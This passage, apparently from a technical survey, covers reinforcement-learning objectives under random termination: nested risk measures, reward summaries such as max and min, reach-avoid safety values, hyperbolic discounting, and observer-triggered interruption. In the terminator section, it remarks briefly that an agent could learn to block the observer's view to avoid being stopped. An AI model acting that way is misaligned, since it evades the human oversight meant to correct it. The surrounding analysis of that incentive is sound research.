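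More generally, an agent that considers only the worst share q of outcomes at each step multiplies the hazard by 1/q and values the session at 10q. At q = 0.1, the session ends in all of the worst tenth of outcomes, so the agent counts only the present step's reward and the value is 1. It would give up the rest of the session, however large its rewards, for the smallest extra reward now. The same happens for any q below the hazard.

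The CVaR of the total return over the worst half of sessions is 3.43, lower than the nested value of 5, even though researchers often describe recursive objectives as more cautious. The 50% CVaR of a gamble is its lowest mean under any distribution that makes no outcome more than twice as likely as it really is. For the total return, the outcomes are session lengths, and the worst distribution doubles the probability of each length, starting with the shortest, until the probabilities sum to one. No session then lasts more than seven steps. The nested version can only double the hazard at each step, which leaves some chance of a long session.

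Risk in the rewards has the opposite effect. Suppose a session always lasts ten steps, and a coin toss at each step gives a reward of 0 or 2. The mean total is 10, and the worst half of sessions average about 7.5 because good and bad tosses partly cancel. The nested CVaR is 0, because at every step the agent counts only the outcome with reward 0. If the agent instead received the results of all ten tosses together at the end, its nested CVaR would be about 7.5. The value of a session can therefore depend on how an engineer divides it into steps.

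This makes nested risk hard to interpret. An operator can check a CVaR of 3.43 against a log of session returns. But a nested CVaR of 5 is an average over the worst half of averages that were themselves taken over worst halves, and so on until the session ends, so it doesn't correspond to any statistic of the log. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also find a risk measure easier to motivate and interpret when it applies to the whole return.

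Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, explain why one might use the recursive form. An agent that controls only the risk of the whole return may enter very risky states as long as the overall distribution stays acceptable, which some safety-critical applications can't allow. A recursive agent limits the risk at every step. In the earlier two-step example, it would choose the safe reward of 4 after either first reward, whereas the whole-return agent gambled after a first reward of 0. Mortensen and Talebi add that this extra caution can be desirable or excessive, depending on the application. They treat the two forms as separate modelling choices, neither an approximation of the other.

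### News about when the session will end

Suppose that, before the session starts, someone tells the agent in the running example how many steps the session will last. The agent has no choices to make, so it can't use this information, but a recursive agent may still value the session differently because of it. If the agent learns the length N at the start, every later step is certain and the rest of the session has a value of exactly N, so it applies its certainty equivalent once, to the distribution of N. If it instead learns after each step whether the session continues, it applies the certainty equivalent after every step.

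| Certainty equivalent (D = 0) | Learns the length at the start | Finds out step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 7.19 | 7.19 |
| Power, α = 0.5 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| CVaR, worst half | 3.43 | 5 |

The corresponding whole-return objectives give the same values as the first column. Without time preference, the gap between a recursive objective and its whole-return counterpart therefore equals the agent's gain or loss from early news. The agent with the power function would give up almost three steps' worth of reward to learn the length in advance, while the agent with nested CVaR would give up some reward to avoid learning it. The nested CVaR agent does not dislike early news in general, since it would have preferred to learn all ten coin tosses at once.

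These preferences could cause odd behaviour. If an agent can check how much of its session remains, a designer would want it to check when the answer helps it plan. An agent trained on either of the last two objectives might check, or avoid checking, only because it prefers to learn the answer earlier or later. The entropic agent is indifferent to when it learns the answer, but only because it has no time preference. With a δ below 1, it too prefers to know early.

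In the Epstein–Zin form, lowering α while keeping ρ fixed makes the agent both more risk-averse and more eager for early news, so the two are hard to separate. Stanca uses two gambles to examine what this means for persistent risks. In the first, a single coin toss fixes consumption at 1 or 0 in every future period. In the second, a new toss decides consumption in each period. The single toss settles everything early, which appeals to an agent that likes early news, while separate tosses let good periods make up for bad ones. Termination resembles the single toss, since one event removes all later reward.

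Stanca calls an agent correlation-averse if it prefers the separate tosses despite the delay. He proves that, among recursive agents that prefer early news at every discount factor, the correlation-averse ones are exactly those for which the relative risk aversion of φ never falls as values rise. The Epstein–Zin and Hansen–Sargent forms both meet this condition. He also argues, from experimental evidence, that the Epstein–Zin parameters common in finance make this aversion unreasonably strong. They imply that investors would give up an implausibly large share of their wealth to remove persistence from consumption growth. He proposes a more flexible φ that partly separates risk aversion from the desire for early news.

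### Whether a solution exists

For entropic risk and CVaR, adding a constant to every future value adds the same constant to the certainty equivalent. If a time discount δ is applied outside the certainty equivalent, each round of value iteration therefore multiplies the error by at most δ, as in the risk-neutral case. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz use this to prove that, with bounded non-negative rewards and standard continuity conditions, the recursive equation has exactly one bounded solution and some fixed rule from states to actions is optimal.

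Without a time discount, the guarantee no longer holds, and random ending does not always restore it. Suppose each step in the running example gives a reward of −1 instead of 1, and the agent uses nested CVaR over the worst half. Continuing is now the worse outcome, and because its probability is 0.9, it fills the entire worst half. The objective therefore gives no weight to the session ending at any step, even though the session is certain to end eventually. The equation becomes V = −1 + V, which has no solution, and value iteration falls by 1 in every round. The CVaR of the total return, by contrast, is only −16.6.

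The Epstein–Zin form is harder to analyse, because raising every future value by some amount can raise a power certainty equivalent by more than that amount. Ren and Stachurski (2020), in *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences*, say that the usual contraction condition fails for most of the recursive models economists use. In their graduate textbook *Dynamic Programming*, Sargent and Stachurski (2024) build their general theory to handle such failures.

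For maximisation problems, Ren and Stachurski replace contraction with the requirement that the right-hand side of the Bellman equation increase with future values and be convex in them. They also require two bounds on the value function that a round of value iteration cannot cross, and a round applied to the upper bound must strictly lower it. Under these conditions, the Bellman equation has exactly one continuous solution between the bounds, and value iteration converges to it at a geometric rate from any continuous starting point between them. An optimal policy exists, and a policy is optimal exactly when it picks a maximising action in every state. They show that widely used versions of the Epstein–Zin and risk-sensitive models fit this framework.

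A lower bound above zero on V excludes a false solution. When ρ and α are negative, V = 0 satisfies the Epstein–Zin equation whatever the rewards are, because both sides are infinite. Value iteration that starts from zero, as is common in reinforcement learning, would then stay at zero.

### Learning a certainty equivalent from samples

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms observe one next state at a time and average the resulting estimates. This works for a mean but not for a certainty equivalent. Suppose the entropic agent in the running example already has the correct value of 7.19 for continuing. The certainty equivalent of what follows the current step should be 6.19. If the agent estimates it from one sampled outcome, φ⁻¹ undoes φ, and the estimates average 6.47, the plain mean. With two samples they average 6.36. An agent trained on single samples would end up risk-neutral and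 value the session at 10.

Peng and Guo (2026), in *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility*, show that this bias grows with the curvature of φ⁻¹ and with the spread of future values, so it is worst for very risk-averse agents. Their method, Certainty Equivalent Learning, trains one neural network for the certainty equivalent, another for the policy and a third for the value. It repeats three updates:

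1. Simulate several next states from each state and action, average φ(V′) over them, and train the first network so that φ of its output matches that average.
2. Change the policy to maximise the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, using the first network for the future.
3. Train the value network to match the result.

The first update avoids the bias because it fits the average of φ(V′), which samples estimate correctly, and applies φ⁻¹ only implicitly. It requires a simulator that can start from the same state more than once.

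Peng and Guo tested the method on control problems with exponential certainty equivalents, a model of an economy with Epstein–Zin preferences, and a problem of dividing savings among assets. They compared the results with exact solutions or conventional numerical ones where available. On most problems, the learned functions satisfied the Bellman equation and the conditions for an optimal policy to within 0.0001 to 0.001 on new simulated states. All the problems run over an infinite horizon, so we cannot infer from these results how well the method handles an abrupt drop to a terminal value.

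Mortensen and Talebi study how many samples learning needs in the worst case for a family of recursive objectives that includes entropic risk, CVaR and a mean-variance criterion. They assume finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a simulator that produces a next state on request. Their discount factor is outside the certainty equivalent, so it acts as a time preference δ, and a random ending would have to be modeled as a transition to an ended state.

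Each objective in the family has its own utility function u. Apart from logarithmic terms, their upper bound on the number of samples grows with the square of u(−H), where H = 1/(1−δ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. For a risk-neutral agent, u(−H) is just −H. Dividing by that case gives the factor by which each objective raises the bound:

| Recursive objective | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
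|---|---|---|
| CVaR, worst half | 4 | 4 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 100 | 100 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 36 | about 2,600 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | about 3 | about 4.9 million |

Learning with entropic risk is nearly as easy as risk-neutral learning over short horizons but prohibitively hard over long ones. The bounds behind this comparison are upper bounds, and sharper ones exist for particular objectives. But Mortensen and Talebi cite an earlier lower bound of theirs for entropic risk that also grows exponentially with H, so the exponential growth is real. A designer can limit it by choosing a smaller β for longer horizons.

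For some objectives, no number of samples is enough. One such objective values the future at its worst possible outcome, so a bad outcome can lower the value by a large amount however small its probability. Any number of samples could miss an outcome that is rare enough. Epstein–Zin utility is outside the family that Mortensen and Talebi study, but it has the same discontinuity when D = 0 and α is negative. If sessions end once in a million steps, an agent that has never seen one end would value its future highly, although the true value is zero.

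Chang (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning*, tested the Epstein–Zin objective on market data. The agent divided its wealth among 110 South Korean exchange-traded funds, using daily prices. Chang trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy using a learned value function, and estimated the certainty equivalent from several sampled next states. The comparison agents used the same algorithm to maximise either a discounted sum of returns or a mean-variance score at each step. The table gives averages over ten splits of the data into an earlier training period and a later test period.

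| Objective | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak | Cumulative return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 1.22 | 12.3% | −6.5% |
| Mean-variance | 1.43 | 13.7% | −3.7% |
| Recursive utility | 2.07 | 10.4% | 8.2% |

The Sharpe ratio measures return per unit of volatility. Recursive utility did best on all three measures, but the evidence is weak. Chang ran one trial per split, and the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across splits is about 1, which is larger than the gap between the first and last rows. The discounted-sum agent also has a clearly positive average Sharpe ratio but an average loss, which is odd.

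The experiment is also a poor test of what makes recursive utility distinctive. The formula requires a current reward, so Chang counts a fraction of the agent's wealth as "consumption" but never withdraws it. The agent therefore gives up no wealth by consuming and doesn't face the trade-off between present and future that Chang likens to a survival instinct. Holding equal amounts of every fund gave a Sharpe ratio of 2.3 to 2.7, higher than PPO achieved with any of the three objectives.

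## Replacing the sum with the best, the worst or another summary

Certainty equivalents change how an agent treats chance. A designer can instead keep the plain average over sessions and change how each session is scored, for example by using its highest reward rather than its total. The agent is then risk-neutral about the new score, but it may care much less about how long the session lasts.

In the running example every reward is 1, so the highest, lowest, last and average rewards of a session are all 1, whatever its length. An agent that maximises any of these would end the session immediately in exchange for a single reward of 1.1. An agent that maximises the sum would refuse, because the rewards in a session add up to 10 on average.

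### Tasks that suit each summary

Suppose an agent writes a new draft of a document at each step, the reward is the draft's quality, and the user keeps the best draft when the session ends. The maximum reward measures what the user gets, while the sum would favour writing many mediocre drafts. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same problem in drug design, where methods that maximise the total reward, or the reward of the final molecule, can miss an excellent molecule that appears midway.

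| Summary | A task it fits | Effect of one more step on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | keeping the best draft or molecule | raises it or leaves it unchanged |
| Minimum | sending data along a path that is only as fast as its slowest link | lowers it or leaves it unchanged |
| Last value | handing over the work in whatever state it has reached | replaces it |
| Mean | keeping up the quality of service per customer | moves it towards the new reward |
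| Mean divided by standard deviation (the Sharpe ratio) | investing for steady returns | can raise or lower it |

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the maximum can also make searching easier. An agent scored on the best state it finds doesn't have to learn when to stop, and it isn't penalised for passing through worse states on the way to a better one. They trained agents to simplify diagrams of quantum processes in sessions of 20 steps. The agent scored on its best diagram reached the best performance in about half as many training steps as the agent that maximised total improvement. In sessions of many hundreds of steps, however, they found that learning with the maximum could start slowly, perhaps because an untrained agent mostly makes things worse and so earns no reward.

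### Early and late results

In this example, two policies each write up to three drafts. The quick policy's drafts score 10, 2 and 1, and the slow policy's score 1, 3 and 11. After each of the first two drafts, the session continues with probability 0.9. It therefore ends after one draft with probability 0.1, after two with probability 0.09, and after three with probability 0.81.

| Summary | Quick, never cut short | Slow, never cut short | Quick, random ending | Slow, random ending |
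|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 13 | 15 | 12.61 | 12.61 |
| Maximum | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9.28 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 1.99 | 1 |
| Last value | 1 | 11 | 1.99 | 9.28 |
| Mean | 4.33 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.33 |

With random ending, the two policies have the same expected sum, but a user who keeps the best draft should choose the quick policy. The slow policy writes the best draft of either policy, but one session in five ends before it does. A user who receives only the last draft should still choose the slow policy. Under the minimum, random ending helps the quick policy, because sessions that end early leave out one or both of its bad drafts.

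The Sharpe ratio is undefined for a session of one step, because a single reward has no spread. A tenth of these sessions last one step, so a designer who uses the ratio must decide what value to give those one-step sessions.

We can calculate these averages from each step's change to the score, as we did earlier for utilities. Under the maximum, each draft is rewarded only for its improvement on the best so far. The slow policy's drafts improve the best by 1, 2 and 8, so its expected maximum is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 8 = 9.28. Nägele and colleagues use this method to turn any function of a session's rewards into ordinary additive reward, provided the agent can see enough of its reward history to calculate each change.

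### Recursive reward aggregation

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the Bellman equation instead of the rewards. The method summarizes a list of rewards with a statistic made up of one or more numbers. The designer specifies the statistic's initial value for an empty list, an update that combines each reward with the statistic of the rewards after it, and a function that converts the final statistic into a score.

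| Summary | Initial value | Update with reward r | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | total → r + total | total |
| Maximum | −∞ | best → max(r, best) | best |
| Minimum | +∞ | worst → min(r, worst) | worst |
| Mean | count 0, total 0 | count + 1, total + r | total / count |

The updates run backwards from the last reward. For the slow policy's three drafts, the count and total used for the mean go from (0, 0) to (1, 11), (2, 14) and (3, 15), and dividing the final total by the count gives 5.

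If nothing is random, the same updates give a Bellman equation. Write τ(s) for the statistic of the rewards from state s onwards, and r ▷ τ for the update. Then

τ(s) = initial value, if s is terminal
τ(s) = r ▷ τ(s′), otherwise

and the value of s is the read-out of τ(s). For the sum, this is the ordinary equation without discounting. The initial value does the job of the terminal value, and zero is no longer a neutral choice. With an initial value of 0, for example, the minimum of any list of positive rewards would be 0.

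Tang and colleagues prove that the equation has a unique solution if the update is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the difference between any two estimates by at least a fixed factor. The plain maximum is not a contraction, because when the current reward is low, best future rewards of 7 and 8 still differ by 1 after the update. Discounting the future best, as in max(r, γ × best) with γ below 1, makes the update a contraction. The framework excludes the median because calculating it exactly requires memory that grows with the length of the session.

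Choosing actions also requires that a better future remain better after the agent combines it with earlier rewards. The maximum and minimum never reverse the order of two futures, but the mean can. Suppose an agent first receives 0, then either takes a 5 and stops or collects 4 at each of ten more steps. Counting only the rewards from the second step on, taking the 5 gives the higher mean. With the first 0 included, taking the 5 gives a mean of 2.5, while the ten steps give 3.64. The optimality equation in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* assumes that one policy is best from every state, but no such policy exists in this example.

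### What the agents learned

Tang and colleagues tested several summaries in a small grid, a windy two-dimensional world and three physics simulations. In the grid, the discounted maximum made the agent ignore penalties along the way and take a short path, while the minimum made it more cautious. The simulated tasks were landing a spacecraft, hopping on one leg and walking on four legs, and the team averaged the results of these over four training runs.

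| Objective | Lunar Lander | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | smooth landing | strong overall | stable, efficient walking |
| Discounted maximum | hard thrusts and a risk of crashing | lunges and loses balance | runs too fast and rolls over |
| Minimum | cautious descent | applies no force and falls | stays near the ground and collapses |
| Discounted sum minus variance | hovers without landing | steady, with slightly lower reward | steady, with longer sessions |

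They attribute Hopper's fall under the minimum to the penalty for movement, which the agent avoids by staying still. Termination probably adds to the problem, because once a fall ends the episode, no later reward can lower the minimum, so the agent has little reason to stay upright.

They also trained agents to divide money among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, using data from 2006 to 2021. Their method had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.12 in the test years, compared with 0.48 for the method of Nägele and colleagues and 0.29 for an older approximation. The standard deviations across five training runs were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22, so the ranking is uncertain. When Nägele and colleagues ran the same task, training on the exact Sharpe ratio raised the ratio from 10.51 to 13.33 in the training years but made no real difference in the test years (0.51 against 0.53), which suggests that the agents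 had overfitted.

### Putting the ending inside the equation

For a sum, multiplying the future value V′ by γ is the same as averaging over whether the session ends. For a maximum, these give two different equations:

- Averaging over the ending: V = (1−γ)r + γ max{r, V′}
- Multiplying the future by γ: V = max{r, γV′}

In the first equation, 1−γ is the chance that the current step is the last, in which case only its own reward counts. Working backwards from the slow policy's last draft gives 11, then 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.2, then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10.2 = 9.28, which is the correct expected maximum. The second equation gives 8.91 because it ignores the weaker drafts the user could keep if the session ended early. If the quick policy's first draft scored 9 instead of 10, the second equation would wrongly prefer the quick policy.

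Multiplying by γ causes worse errors under the minimum. It values the quick policy at 0.81 and the slow one at 1, while the true averages are 1.99 and 1. In the running example, it gives an endless stream of 1s a minimum of 0 instead of 1.

Robotics researchers use the averaged form to check whether a robot can reach a target without first entering a forbidden region. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by two margins: l(s) is negative inside the target, and g(s) is positive inside the forbidden region. The score of a path is the lowest value, over all possible stopping times, of the larger of l at that time and the highest g up to then. A negative score means that the robot reaches the target without failing first, so the agent minimises the score. Their reach-avoid equation is

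V(s) = (1−γ) max{l(s), g(s)} + γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), minₐ V(s′) } }

The first term covers a session that ends now. The second takes the better of the robot's present position and its future, but a failure now overrides both.

For example, take a robot on a safe path k steps from its target, with l equal to 1 before the target and −1 inside it, and g always −1. The equation gives V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, this is negative up to six steps away. At seven steps, the robot is more likely to be stopped than to arrive, so V is positive and the state is classed as a failure. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 68 steps. Hsu and colleagues prove that such errors are always cautious, meaning that the predicted set of successful starting states never includes one from which success is impossible. The set grows as γ rises and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set as γ approaches 1.

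Multiplying the margins by γ at each step would give −γᵏ in this example, which is negative at any distance. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) offers this form as an option to encourage the agent to reach its goal sooner. Over a fixed number of steps, the multiplication never changes a margin's sign, so it classifies states correctly, but it scores a late crash as less severe than an early one.

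The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents discounting in this field as a way to guarantee that learning converges. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026), El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues object that some discounted equations converge by changing the meaning of the reachability value, and they propose one that preserves that meaning. The objection is fair if γ is only a numerical aid, but if the robot really has a 10% chance of being switched off at each step, discounting correctly gives a distant target a lower value.

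Hsu and colleagues compared their reach-avoid objective with a sum of costs in a task where a particle had to steer between obstacles. The sum worked well only with a suitable penalty for failure, and even then the paths often passed close to obstacles. The form of the objective was not the only difference, because the sum used γ = 0.95 and the reach-avoid objective used γ = 0.9999. The guarantee of caution applies only to exact solutions. With a neural network, the false-success rate in a lunar-landing task was 20%. A false success is a state from which the network predicts success but the learned policy fails.

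### When the maximum depends on chance

The average of a maximum is generally higher than the maximum of the averages, because a gamble can raise the agent's best result so far but cannot lower it. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example in which the agent first receives 6, then chooses between an even chance of 12 or 0 and an even chance of 9 or 7.

| Second reward | Average of the maximum | Maximum of the averages |
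|---|---|---|
| 12 or 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 9 or 7 | 8 | 8 |

Averaging the future before comparing it with the 6 leads to the wrong gamble. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that when the policy is random, their version of PPO maximises the summary of expected rewards rather than the expected summary. They consider both objectives legitimate, but a user who keeps the best draft wants the second, which here is the expected maximum.

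A random ending causes the same error even if nothing else is random. For example, if three drafts score 5, 1 and 11, with the same 0.9 chance of continuing after each of the first two, the true expected maximum is 0.19 × 5 + 0.81 × 11 = 9.86. The averaged equation gives 9.5 because it values an end after the second draft at 1, even though the user still has the 5. It was exact for the slow policy only because each of that policy's drafts was better than the one before. Multiplying the future value by γ instead of averaging gives 8.91.

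The remedy is state augmentation with the best reward so far, b. Let b′ = max(b, r) be the best after the current step. Then

V(s, b) = E[ (1−γ)b′ + γV(s′, b′) ]

which gives 9.86 for the three drafts. Veviurko and colleagues derive a similar equation for the discounted maximum and prove that it converges. The minimum needs the same correction. In an example from Nägele and colleagues, the first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. The best plan gambles after a 1 and takes the 0 after a −1, for an average minimum of −0.15. An agent that can't see its first reward takes the 0 both times under the earlier method they tested, and averages −0.5.

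Learning the distribution of the future maximum also avoids averaging too soon. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use a related method to predict whether a humanoid robot will fall or collide. They draw a random number of steps to look ahead, record the worst safety signal within those steps, and train a network on the average of these records. If training never uses the network's own estimate for later steps, this average is exactly the expected worst signal of a randomly ending session. The full method sometimes uses that estimate, which lets it learn from partial runs but brings back some averaging inside the maximum.

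Chen and colleagues evaluate a fixed policy. An agent that chooses its own actions must know its best result so far, even if it has learned the whole distribution of future results. If its best result so far is 6, the gamble on 12 or 0 is better, but if it has no result yet, it should take the 9 or 7.

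## When the chance of ending is unknown or depends on the agent

The agents discussed so far mostly knew the hazard and could not influence it. Designers often cannot assume either. A new service has no record of how long its users stay, and a passenger is more likely to stop a self-driving car that brakes hard. If the agent doesn't know the hazard, it should discount at a rate that changes as the session goes on. If its behaviour affects the hazard, it has a reason to prevent the ending or to bring it about.

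### Learning the hazard by surviving

Suppose the session reaches step t with probability e^(−λt), where the hazard rate λ is constant during a session but unknown to the agent. The running example's continuation probability of 0.9 corresponds to a λ of about 0.105. We can describe the agent's belief about λ with a gamma distribution over the positive numbers, with shape m, rate b and mean m/b. Averaging e^(−λt) over this belief gives S(t), the agent's probability of reaching step t.

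1. The density of the belief at λ is b^m λ^(m−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(m), where the constant Γ(m) makes the total probability one.
2. Multiplying the density by e^(−λt) turns e^(−bλ) into e^(−(b+t)λ). The integral of λ^(m−1) e^(−(b+t)λ) over all λ is Γ(m)/(b+t)^m.
3. The constants cancel, which leaves S(t) = (b/(b+t))^m = 1/(1 + t/b)^m.

With m = 1 and k = 1/b, this is 1/(1+kt), the hyperbolic discount function that psychologists have fitted to the choices of people, monkeys, rats and pigeons. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, credit the derivation to a 1998 paper by Sozou and point out that an ordinary discount factor corresponds to an agent that is certain of its hazard.

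The table compares a known hazard with a gamma belief that has the same mean hazard rate (m = 2 and b = 19).

| Step t | Chance of reaching it, known hazard | Chance of reaching it, unknown hazard | Chance of then continuing, unknown hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.903 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.429 | 0.934 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.237 | 0.951 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.076 | 0.972 |

The true hazard never changes during a session, but the agent's estimate of it falls, because sessions with a high hazard have mostly ended already. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) show that after t steps the agent's belief is still a gamma distribution, with the same shape m and a rate of b + t, so the expected hazard rate is m/(b+t). They also prove that, with bounded rewards, expected total reward is finite if m is above 1. With m = 1, the running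 example would have an infinite value.

Uncertainty about the hazard matters less to a risk-averse agent. With the belief in the table, the mean session length rises from 10 steps to about 19.5, because a few sessions have a very low hazard and last a long time. At β = 0.1, the entropic value of the total return rises only from 7.19 to about 8.4.

### Updating the belief or resetting the clock

Hyperbolic discounting is often called inconsistent because people who discount this way often change their minds as a reward comes closer. An agent with an unknown hazard need not change its mind. Suppose it can have a reward of 10 at one step or 10.8 at the next.

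If the choice comes at step 0, waiting is worth 0.903 × 10.8, or about 9.75, so the agent takes the 10. If the choice comes at step 19, an agent planning from the start has a 0.25 chance of reaching step 19 and a 0.237 chance of reaching step 20. The 10 is then worth 2.5 and the 10.8 is worth 2.56, so the agent plans to wait.

At step 19, an agent that has updated its belief puts the chance of continuing at 0.237/0.25, or 0.949. Waiting is then worth 10.25, so it keeps to its plan. An agent that resets its clock instead uses the original 0.903, values waiting at 9.75, and abandons the plan to take the 10.

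The updating agent is consistent for any survival function S. At step t, it weights a reward at a later step τ by S(τ)/S(t), the chance of reaching τ given that it has reached t. Dividing every weight by the same S(t) doesn't change which plan is best. The agent that resets its clock ignores the evidence from having survived nineteen steps. Resetting is correct only at the start of a new session with a newly drawn hazard. If every session has the same hazard, the agent should carry its belief over, and its discounting will become exponential as it learns the true rate.

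Fedus and colleagues were the first to use hyperbolic discounting in deep reinforcement learning. Because a hyperbolic function is a weighted average of exponential ones, their method trains a neural network to predict the value of each action under many discount factors at once, and the agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum. Predicting values over several horizons also often improved a strong conventional agent, whether or not it used hyperbolic discounting to choose its actions. But the weights stay the same however long the session has lasted, so the agent in effect always discounts as if the session had just begun. Schultheis and colleagues objected that the resulting policy is static, whereas the best policy under hyperbolic discounting depends on elapsed time.

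Moghimi and colleagues corrected this in 2026 by letting the weights change. If wᵢ is the initial weight on discount factor γᵢ, its weight at step t is

wᵢ γᵢᵗ / Σⱼ wⱼ γⱼᵗ

If we read the initial weights as probabilities, this is Bayes' rule applied to the fact that the session has reached step t. For example, an agent that starts with equal weights on continuation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.98 puts 88% of its weight on 0.98 after ten steps.

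They compared this version with the fixed-weight one on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game. The corrected agent did better in 39 games, with a mean improvement of about 40% and a median of 18%. An agent that could see the elapsed time but kept the inconsistent objective did worse than the corrected one, so the extra input does not explain the gain. The runs lasted only 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million. Atari games also don't end at a constant hazard drawn at random, so the results are evidence about training, not about how well the method handles an unknown hazard.

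### An observer who can interrupt

The derivation of the discounted sum separates the chance of reaching a step from the reward at that step, which we can't do if the agent's actions affect the hazard. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies a case in which an observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, stops the agent after too much bad behaviour.

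In their termination Markov decision process, each action in each state has a cost that the agent cannot see. The observer adds these costs up. If the running total is C, the chance of interruption at that step is

1 / (1 + e^(−(C−θ)))

where θ measures the observer's tolerance. A θ of about 2.2 gives a 10% hazard when C is zero, as in the running example. The hazard rises to 23% when C is 1, 45% when C is 2 and 69% when C is 3. Good behaviour can have a negative cost, which makes up for earlier mistakes.

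The agent has to infer the costs from the interruptions. Steps without an interruption also provide evidence, because an observer who lets the session continue is less likely to be near the limit. Tennenholtz and colleagues choose the costs that make the record of interruptions and continuations most probable. They prove that the error in an action's estimated cost shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action.

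If the agent knows the costs, it needs to remember only the accumulated cost, C, to act optimally. This is state augmentation again, with accumulated cost in place of accumulated reward. The practical algorithm, TermPG, trains three networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate, so that the agent doesn't avoid an action merely because it has seldom tried it. TermPG also replaces the constant discount factor with the estimated chance of continuing at the current C.

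They tested it in a driving game that rewards overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger disliked the agent collecting coins. In another, five people marked where they would have stopped the drive, and a model trained on their 512 interruptions acted as the passenger. The table gives average rewards over five training runs for both versions and for two small arcade games with hidden costs. Policy gradient is the standard method of adjusting a policy directly to increase reward.

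| Task | Policy gradient | Policy gradient with a fixed penalty for being stopped | TermPG | TermPG without the varying discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, coins | 5.3 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Driving, human judgments | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Space Invaders | 5.2 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 0.5 |

Varying the discount accounts for much of the benefit. The advantage over a fixed penalty is uncertain in the task with human judgments, where the standard deviations are 1.3 and 1.7.

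Tennenholtz and colleagues stress that avoiding termination does not conflict with maximising reward, since an agent that survives longer collects more reward. This holds when rewards are positive. In their model, avoiding termination also benefits the observer, because the agent can avoid interruption only by doing less of what the observer dislikes. If the agent could block the observer's view, an agent trained with the same method would learn that doing so lowers the hazard.

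### Running out of resources

Sessions can also end because the agent runs out of something it needs, such as money, fuel or a user's patience. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) model this in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* with a budget B that rises and falls with the agent's rewards, and the session ends when the budget reaches zero. The agent cannot lose more than it has, so a reward R counts as max(−B, R). They call this limited liability, as when a company's owners are not responsible for its unpaid debts.

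Their example is an assistant whose user will leave if accumulated satisfaction falls to zero. Satisfaction is now 10, and the assistant can give three kinds of answer.

| Answer | Change in satisfaction | Mean | Mean with losses capped at 10 | Chance that the user stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Moderate | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 90% |
| Extreme | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 95% |

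If only one answer remains, an agent that maximises expected capped reward gives the extreme answer. This is reckless from the user's point of view, because the whole loss of 100 still happens, but only 10 of it counts for the agent.

The same objective makes the agent cautious when many answers remain. Suppose that, if the user stays, the rest of the conversation is worth V to the agent, whatever the level of satisfaction. Asking for more detail is then worth 1 + V, the moderate answer 8 + 0.9V and the extreme answer 9 + 0.95V, so asking is best if V is above 160. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' exact calculation, where the value of the future does depend on satisfaction, the agent stops choosing the risky answer once the horizon reaches some length between 100 and 200 steps.

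They prove four general results:

- If the budget is large enough, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward at every step. The budget needed for this falls as the end of the horizon approaches.
- If the budget is small and enough future reward is at stake, the agent chooses the action most likely to keep the session going for one more step. Let L be the immediate reward this gives up, and let v̄ and v̲ be the highest and lowest future values across budgets. It is enough for the action to raise the chance of survival by (L + v̄ − v̲)/v̄, which typically shrinks as the horizon grows.
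- A similar condition makes the agent choose the action with the best chance of surviving to the horizon.
- If the budget is small and few steps remain, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected gains and ignores the size of its possible losses.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues call these behaviours risk-averse and risk-seeking, but note that the terms don't refer to the curvature of a utility function, as they usually do. In both cases, the agent is risk-neutral about its own total reward. The cap on losses makes it reckless, and the prospect of losing future reward makes it cautious.

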